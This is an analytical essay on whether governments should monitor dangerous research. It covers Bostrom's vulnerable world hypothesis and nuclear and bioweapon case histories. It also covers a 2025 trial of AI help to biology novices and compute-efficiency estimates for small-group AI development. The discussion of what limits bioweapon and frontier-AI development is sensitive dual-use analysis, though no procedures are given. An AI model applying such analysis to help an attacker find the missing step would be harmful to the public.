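# Monitoring Dangerous Ideas and Research

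## Dangerous knowledge and the case for watching it

Governments try to prevent nuclear, biological and chemical attacks mainly by keeping track of physical things. Inspectors account for uranium, laboratories vet the staff who handle dangerous pathogens, and export officials decide who may buy the most powerful computer chips. This approach, called materials control, suits cases where the hard part of causing mass harm is getting something scarce. If the hard part is knowing how, the alternative is knowledge control, which means restricting or watching what people investigate, publish, teach or tell each other. In biology, the feared discovery is a method for making a pathogen. In artificial intelligence, it is an algorithm that would make it cheap to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Either would count as dangerous knowledge if it let someone cause mass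 harm with means already within reach.

### Easy nukes

The best-known version of the worry is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the leading figure in nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement had been enough to destroy a city. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

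Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but few colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose he still reaches President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. University physics departments close. Their former members speculate about the danger, and some guess correctly. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret to prove the ban futile, a disgruntled employee lets something slip, and spies carry it abroad. Even without a leak, physicists in other countries would make the same discovery on their own, which historians of science call independent rediscovery.

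Confiscating the ingredients would work no better. Bostrom thinks a civilization cannot give up metal. It could stop making glass, but old pieces would lie scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries from the police. In his "optimistic" scenario, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under constant police raids.

Materials control fails here because the only scarce ingredient is the insight, which has none of the properties that make uranium controllable. Enriching uranium takes energy and a large industrial plant, and Bostrom advises against research on laser isotope separation because it might reduce the need for both. Uranium also has weight, so an inspector can detect theft by comparing what entered a plant with what left it. An idea has no weight or heat to measure, and its owner can share it with a thousand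 people and still have all of it. Nobody can call it back once it has spread. "We can invent but we can't un-invent," as Bostrom and van der Merwe put it in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021).

The idea predates the thought experiment. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that the weapons of the twentieth century had required rare raw materials, protected information or large-scale activities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be different: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for this danger, which remains only a possibility a quarter of a century later.

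Why take it seriously, then? The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, offers a calculation that I-told-you-so accounts of nuclear history tend to leave out. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion costs around $50,000. The B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, came to about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, yet the Manhattan Project that built the first bombs cost more than $20 billion. Energy was never the obstacle. Nielsen adds that dangerous weapons seldom turn up by chance, because the number of possible arrangements of matter is too large for blind search; people find them once understanding tells them where to look. It follows that the absence of an easy catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none exists. He imagines a planet with sands of magnesium under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where fire is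 practically unknown until chemists understand enough to start one, and it then consumes everything in its path. (He did only rough checks on the chemistry.)

### Information hazards

Some of the vocabulary for this problem predates easy nukes. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Falsehoods do not count. The category is very wide and takes in film spoilers and embarrassing secrets, so dangerous knowledge occupies only an extreme corner of it. Three of Bostrom's types bear on monitoring:

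- A **data hazard** lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An **idea hazard** lies in a general idea, without the details. That a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and the mere demonstration that a thing is possible can set others to work on it.
- An **attention hazard** arises when somebody points to information that is already public. There are countless ways of doing harm, and an attacker has to search among them; a defender who publishes a list of the worst vulnerabilities has done the searching for him.

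These differences matter in practice because someone can lock away a blueprint, but an idea may fit into one sentence of a conversation. Attention hazards are awkward for any monitoring body because it needs a description of what it is looking for, and that description would interest the people it hopes to stop. Clumsy suppression also draws attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

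### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons did not turn out to be easy to make, but some similarly destructive technology might. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes this possibility. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He counts scientific ideas as technology, so an insight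 alone could be the capability that makes devastation likely.

He also describes other kinds of vulnerability, including a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first. In vulnerabilities like easy nukes, the danger comes from what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way. For example, if a million people can destroy a city and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With five million such people, it exceeds 99 percent.

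Bostrom considers four ways of stabilizing such a world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change human motives, so that no large population with the usual range of them remains.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks that a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work. Changing motives would achieve surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could, would lower the risk from easy-nukes technologies by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six factors of ten, each equally likely, a halving would make the difference in only a twentieth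 to a tenth of cases, because it covers about 0.3 of one factor. This leaves policing and global governance, a role that some would give to a guardian superintelligence, an AI system limited to preventing catastrophes.

The policing Bostrom has in mind would catch people as they begin to prepare an attack. In his illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. He is sceptical about controlling the knowledge itself and calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since others will rediscover whatever the censor removes. His conclusion therefore does not by itself justify watching research, but his point about timing supports it. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain soon afterwards how anybody could use it to kill on a vast scale, which would leave hours or days to respond. If the materials are as ordinary as glass and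 batteries, police who wait for a suspicious purchase will see nothing in that time. The earlier place to look is the discovery itself, in a laboratory, a notebook or a message. Bostrom supports modest steps in that direction, such as background checks and closer monitoring of scientists in some biological laboratories.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger policing and governance because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected to that omission and to the mood around the paper. Many people in technology were saying that small groups could do ever more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed this for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He cited Anders Sandberg,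 who had plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, with no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

Hanson's objection works well against anyone who says the trend is already visible, but it is weaker against the hypothesis, because a single discovery could end a flat trend overnight. Nielsen points out that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, since it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely even if governance stays as it is, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. But a claim that past experience can hardly refute is also a weak basis for a permanent and costly institution. Hanson's warning that "bad cases make bad law" seems right to the extent that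 the hypothesis is a reason to examine monitoring but is not enough to justify it.

### Thought, inquiry and communication

"Watching research" could mean watching thought, inquiry or communication. Thought happens in a person's head. Inquiry is work that leaves traces outside it, such as experiments, notes and computation. Communication passes the result to somebody else through publication, teaching or a private message. Szilard had his idea on a walk, where no inspector could have observed it. Establishing what a bomb would require took inquiry. He was communicating when he tried to persuade fellow physicists to keep quiet, and somebody who read his letters might have learned the secret he was trying to protect.

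Even a firm defender of openness can still protect thought, speech and inquiry to different degrees. At the end of *Information Hazards*, Bostrom sketches an uncompromising policy under which freedom of thought is unlimited, freedom of speech is "virtually limitless" and freedom of inquiry is only "extremely wide". This order makes sense because experiments, unlike thoughts, can injure people nearby.

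Discoveries that take more work are easier to monitor. Research that needs a large laboratory or months of computation is hard to hide, but an idea that a student can develop with a pencil leaves almost no trace until the student tells someone or acts on it. In the easy-nukes story, the secret eventually comes within reach of any inventive science student. As a dangerous discovery becomes easier to make, monitoring has to move further from laboratories into private notes and conversations, where people have the strongest claim to be left alone.

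### Five premises

Put in full, the case for monitoring research and communication needs five premises.

1. **Some knowledge suffices for catastrophe with available means.** Easy nukes assumes this by stipulation. Real weapons may also demand practised skill, equipment or materials that no written explanation supplies.
2. **Someone can recognize it in time.** Rutherford saw moonshine where Szilard saw a chain reaction. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.
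3. **Watching research and communication can contain it.** Leaks and independent rediscovery are the obvious threats here, and a monitor in one country does not see what researchers find in another.
4. **Nothing less intrusive would do.** Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely supervised companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone owns a machine. If measures of this kind are enough, nobody needs to read scientists' messages.
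5. **The harm avoided outweighs the cost to science and freedom.** Bostrom observed in 2011 that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases no response, and that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

None of the five premises follows from the others. An insight could be deadly and yet look harmless until someone used it, or experts could spot it at once and still fail to contain it. The conclusion needs all five, so each must be tested separately against history, experiments and law. Even someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about 33 percent. A defender of monitoring can answer that a one-in-three chance of averting the ruin of civilization is worth a great deal. That answer bears on whether the benefits of monitoring outweigh its harms, but not on whether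 monitoring can keep the knowledge from spreading. If it can't, the size of the disaster is no reason to monitor.

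## Whether knowledge is enough to make a weapon

Making any known weapon of mass destruction takes a concept, a written procedure, tacit knowledge and materials, whereas in the easy-nukes story an insight is enough because everyone already owns the ingredients and putting them together takes no skill. The concept is the general idea that the weapon can be made, and the written procedure gives the steps in enough detail for somebody to try them. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that written instructions do not convey. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, write that people acquire it through experience and by working in teams, and stress that nobody can get it just by reading journal articles.

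Someone monitoring publications and messages might intercept an idea or instructions, but messages can rarely convey tacit knowledge and never contain materials. The first premise of the case for monitoring is that some knowledge is enough to cause a catastrophe with available means. That premise is therefore true only where attackers already have the skill and the materials but lack the idea or the instructions.

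### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American analysts worried that an unknown number of states would follow the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France in building nuclear weapons, which was known as the "Nth country problem". In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design a bomb from public sources. Censors have blacked out most of the records, but the National Security Archive (2025), an American organisation that collects declassified documents, has published enough to show how the experiment went.

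The two physicists, David Pipkorn and David Dobson, had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's expression might have told them that they were on the right track.

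Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had picked the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was the more appealing problem, and two reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results. The pair learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

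By the mid-1960s, neither the concept nor the theory behind a design was scarce. The physicists pointed out that they knew a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not been sure of, and that they had almost twenty years of published physics to read. Knowing that a bomb was possible gave them the kind of head start that Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

But nobody built anything. An appendix to the report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Plutonium production was the main expense, while the design had cost three salaries. Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics and doubted that a random trio would have succeeded. The three also saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which is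 far more powerful, without test explosions.

Frank dismissed the popular belief that the bomb had a secret that could reach another country on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but understanding was much harder to transfer. American weapons scientists interviewed in the 1990s support his view, estimating that it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist. The Livermore result is compatible with that estimate because a credible design on paper is not a weapon.

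Government reviewers have withheld the titles of the publications that the physicists read, although all of them were public. They may well be right, because a reading list would be an attention hazard. But the list would not supply fissile material, which the National Security Archive still regards as the most significant barrier to proliferation. The first premise, that knowledge is enough to make a weapon, therefore fails for nuclear weapons, and inspectors are right to count uranium.

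### Soviet and American bioweapons

Biology lacks that barrier, because many pathogens occur in nature and most of the equipment has ordinary medical or commercial uses. Officials have often concluded that biological weapons must therefore be easy to make. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that this conclusion wrongly applies a nuclear way of thinking to biology. She says in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that a nuclear programme has to get both material and expertise, while the main obstacle for a biological one is expertise.

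Her evidence comes largely from interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. When the Soviet Union founded an institute called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited excellent virologists, including a famous smallpox expert as director. They still spent about five years learning weapons work, even though weapons scientists from another institute trained them. American veterans told her it had taken them about two decades to feel they knew enough about the organisms they were handling. Experience with one organism helped little with the next, so a programme that switched organisms after a failure had to start again almost from the beginning.

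Moving from a laboratory to a production plant raised the same difficulty. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Kathleen Vogel studied a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to make a militarily useful weapon. The staff's accumulated experience was also needed. Soviet leaders made that experience hard to share by keeping institutes apart for secrecy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, they sometimes had to relax this rule and let a small group of specialists help another team, for instance to scale up production. This suggests that documents alone were not enough.

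Civilian scientists have the same trouble. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory mastering one preparatory step from a published experiment, then could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. In another of her examples, Western physicists suspected their Soviet colleagues of fabricating unusually good measurements on sapphire. After the Cold War, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed them the technique, which was to grease a thread with oil from his own skin. The British needed another year of practice to match his results, but they kept trying because they had seen it work.

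This is strong evidence that downloading a paper does not make somebody a weapons scientist. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, in which someone releases a contagious pathogen without caring where it goes. The Soviet and American programmes spent much of their effort on making products that an army could store, load and aim. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so this person would have fewer problems to solve. It is uncertain how many fewer, and five years or two decades may be a poor guide to the time needed.

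### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a non-state group seeking mass casualties. It had around 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with the help of insiders, some of them in prison. Philipp Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of that research, used it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* to ask why the biological effort failed.

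The head of that effort had begun doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Several times between 1990 and 1993, the cult released large quantities of material in and around Tokyo, believing it to be deadly. No one is known to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally breathed it in. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

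Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, because solving any one problem would have left several others. One was a lack of tacit knowledge, as the programme's head knew viruses but had no practical feel for bacteria. But the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain. It avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace an order. This suggests that expertise is not the only serious barrier in biology. Access to pathogens was loosely controlled compared with access to nuclear materials, but the fear of leaving a paper trail seems to have pushed the cult towards worse sources.

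Aum's chemical programme, by contrast, produced the nerve agent sarin. The cult killed people with it on several occasions and attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) covers the launch of the first edition of a study by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Danzig said at the launch that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Of the historical cases, sarin comes closest to satisfying the first premise, but the cult still needed trained people, money and a large production plant that police might have found.

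One idiosyncratic cult is too little evidence to establish how hard bioterrorism is. Bleek notes that Aum bungled much of what it tried and that a later group might be more careful. He also thinks Aum's persistence matters, because its members kept going after each failure and nobody stopped them. Neighbours complained about the smell of one release and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

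### Horsepox and the falling price of skill

Much of this history is decades old, and biotechnology companies have since worked hard to make laboratory work easier. The strongest recent example is horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed to be extinct in nature. In 2018 the virologists Ryan Noyce and David Evans, with Seth Lederman, a physician whose company Tonix funded the work, published an account of how they had recreated it from commercially made DNA. According to press reports, the work took about six months and cost about $100,000, which is within reach of a modest laboratory and a tiny fraction of the cost of a reactor.

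The experiment is better evidence about materials than about skill. It showed that someone who wanted the virus no longer needed a sample and could use a published sequence and a DNA supplier instead, which is why screening DNA orders matters so much. But Evans's laboratory had long experience with this family of viruses, and the published account does not show that a beginner could have done the same.

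People have long disputed whether beginners will catch up. Marris and colleagues quote a policy article that described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" and therefore on one of the main barriers to biological weapons. They think such claims exaggerate what engineers have achieved, and that promoters of the field have reasons to make biology sound easier than it is. A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, took the opposite view and suggested that online tools and communities were helping tacit knowledge to spread. Both sides argued mostly from general trends, and neither could point to an experiment in which beginners attempted the work in a laboratory.

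### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that model the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received only laboratory safety training and four hours of instruction on how to use AI models. They had to work out the procedures themselves and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the results did not know which group a sample came from.

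Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. On growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, the AI group did somewhat better, at 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, and finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

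Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The planners had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models of mid-2025 do not seem to have turned novices into virologists, but the trial cannot rule out a useful amount of help.

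A small improvement at each step of a long project may also matter more than it seems. For example, a project of 20 steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success and no second attempts, succeeds about 12 percent of the time. If each step has a 95 percent chance, the project succeeds about 36 percent of the time. Real projects allow second attempts, so a failed step adds delay and expense but is less likely to end the project.

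Some of the results challenge both camps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Written advice evidently left out something that people could learn by watching. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. Some of what scholars call tacit knowledge may have seemed to require a teacher only because nobody had filmed it.

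The trial also left out much of the work of making a weapon. Participants did the tasks separately in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and never had to acquire materials, set up a site or hide. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### What developers report about newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have come out by early October 2026. Evidence on the newer models comes mainly from the companies that make them. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help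 with novel chemical or biological weapons.

That finding and the trial are compatible because they concern different people. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not notice that anything is wrong. A model could therefore be useful to a state programme but of little use to an amateur. The companies' verdicts are also hard for outsiders to check. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines Anthropic's later finding on Claude Mythos 5.1, urges the company to enlist more experts and criticises it for having developed no new automated tests for this threshold since at least late May. It also says the existing tests may not have revealed everything the model could do.

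Evidence from actual use has begun to appear, after earlier examples that came mostly from research settings. In September 2026 The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* covered a company report on misuse. A former official who read the report in advance called it "chilling" and linked the misuse to state sponsors. Still, a blocked request shows what somebody wanted, not what they could have built. In its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects AI to lower the barriers as it improves. That seems likely, though nobody has measured how much any current model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

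### When knowledge is the bottleneck

How useful information is to an attacker depends on what the attacker can already do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes beginners, who face a learning curve that may be impossibly steep, from civilian biologists, who might need years, and from former weapons scientists, who would mostly need to refresh old skills. A beginner can't carry out the work a new paper describes, but a specialist with a working laboratory might find in it the only part that was missing. Disputes over the publication of experiments on mousepox and H5N1 bird flu make most sense with such specialists in mind.

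So the premise is strongest for a fairly small number of trained people, most of whom work in institutions that employers and governments already know. This is a reason to pay attention to laboratories and teams, but not much of a reason to read everybody's messages. Even attention to people can go wrong. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay in their old institutes so that they would not go to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed with the policy at the time, but later concluded that at some institutes it had kept alive the shared expertise it was supposed to contain, because no individual there knew how to make a weapon but the team did.

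Her research also suggests that oversight can help even when it doesn't catch a message. People who fear detection split up their work, restrict who may talk to whom, and cannot ask outsiders for help, which slows learning. A modest risk of discovery may therefore do a good deal of damage to a secret programme.

These protections last only as long as the work needs experienced people. If laboratory equipment or an AI system takes over the steps that now depend on experience, a written procedure will be enough for many more attackers to make a biological weapon. This is already the case with software, since a computer will run a correct program for someone who could never have written it.

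## Whether an algorithmic insight is enough to build a superintelligence

Tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier in AI than in biology, and the larger barrier is computation. Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can count much as they count uranium. An algorithmic insight is an idea that lets an AI system reach a given capability with less computation, or reach a new capability. For AI, the first premise of the case for monitoring therefore depends on whether such an insight could reduce the computation required so much that a small group could build a superintelligence with the chips it already has.

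### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure the value of an insight by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If an old algorithm trains a model with C operations (single additions or multiplications) and a new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C), the new algorithm's gain is f(C). With a gain of 3, a training run that used 3,000 chips for a month would need only 1,000 chips for the same time.

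Many estimates treat f as a constant, which implies that an improvement gives the same threefold gain to a company with a huge data centre and a student with one chip. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the gain vary with compute, C. If f(C) rises steeply, an insight is most useful to whoever has the most chips, and a small group that learns the secret gains little.

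The resources needed to find an insight also differ from those needed to use it. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind found that developers with more computation should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. Their experiments took about 10²³ operations, but the result can be stated in one sentence.

### Discoveries that needed few chips

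Most of the insights behind current models took much less computation to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

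About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak speed. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight older chips. Eight H100s at peak speed would finish them in less than an hour and a half.

A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing one method of splitting training across many chips took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

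Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments and later checks that an idea still helps in larger models, so discovery took more computation than he counts. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. On the other hand, most of the researchers behind these innovations had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly.

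The catalogue's bigger limitation for the first premise is that it covers only the resources needed to find ideas. The transformer has been public since 2017, but nine years later the most capable models still come from companies with enormous data centres.

### What the brain suggests

A stronger reason to expect AI that needs far fewer resources is that people learn so efficiently. Somebody who hears and reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million in 20 years, while leading language models train on trillions. The brain does this on about 20 watts. Since a physical system can learn to reason from thousands of times less language than current algorithms use, better algorithms must be possible.

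Estimates of how much computation the brain performs are very uncertain and differ by many factors of ten. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years of growing up, which a single H100 could match in the same time. If the rate is a thousand times higher, the total is about what one of the largest AI companies uses to train a leading model. The comparison with the brain therefore leaves open whether a small group could train a superintelligence.

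One objection is that a child does not start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the brain. But whatever evolution passes on through the genes has to fit in a genome of less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the recipe is fairly short. A short recipe can still be very hard to find, and evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. This suggests that size matters even with a good algorithm. The brain is a reason to believe that a more efficient method exists, but it provides little evidence about how soon anybody will find that method or how many insights it will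 take.

### Gains that grow with scale

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms for pretraining language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which discoveries had produced these gains. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements changed the computation needed by less than a factor of 2.

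The changes they tested, together with the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlapped. Including published estimates for changes the team could not test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

To find the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns. After subtracting the prediction error that no model can remove, they found that the remaining error fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage keeps growing as C increases. Setting the two errors equal makes f(C) proportional to C^0.28, since 1 − 0.067/0.093 is about 0.28. Each hundredfold increase in the old algorithm's budget therefore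 multiplies the gain by about 3.6. In the experiments, the gain rose from about 8 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. They arrived at a total gain of about 3,360:

- The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- Chinchilla scaling contributed 3.7. It replaced an earlier rule that put too much computation into larger models and too little into more data.
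- All the other changes together contributed about 2.6.

The first two gains depend on scale. They account for 88 percent of the reconstructed total, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. A developer who worked with only 10¹⁶ operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold from algorithms over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law.

The exact total is uncertain because the 2023 budget is more than ten thousand times larger than any in the experiments. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent moves the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. The study also leaves out the training that follows pretraining, which has become much more important since 2023. The finding that the transformer helps more at larger scales is better supported. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*,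 from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale and notes that some other advances help little, or even do harm, in small models.

Evidence from finished models is similar. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to computation. Better methods mattered far more below the frontier. The computation needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

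Insights have therefore made it much cheaper to match an old model, but they have not replaced scale in building the best one. Even the cheap models may depend partly on scale. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models", whose outputs help train other models, among the possible sources of a company's advantage. A small group that used a teacher model would still depend on somebody else's large training run.

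However, history may understate what a small group could do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past gains depended on scale but suggest this may reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had much more reason to seek algorithms that work well in huge models than ones that work well in small models. Barnett likewise thinks strict limits on chips could push researchers towards methods that need fewer of them.

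### Sixteen chips and Grok 4

One draft treaty would let anybody run up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At peak speed, 16 H100s perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in two years. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so the actual total would be lower. xAI's Grok 4, a leading model released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 500 times the two-year total at peak speed.

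The group could match Grok 4 once better algorithms had cut the required computation 500-fold. If the requirement falls r-fold every year, this takes ln 500 / ln r years, and the training itself takes two more. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a million-fold gap, which would apply if a superintelligence took 10³⁰ operations to train with current algorithms, a figure used only for illustration.

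| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time to close a 500-fold gap | Time to close a million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

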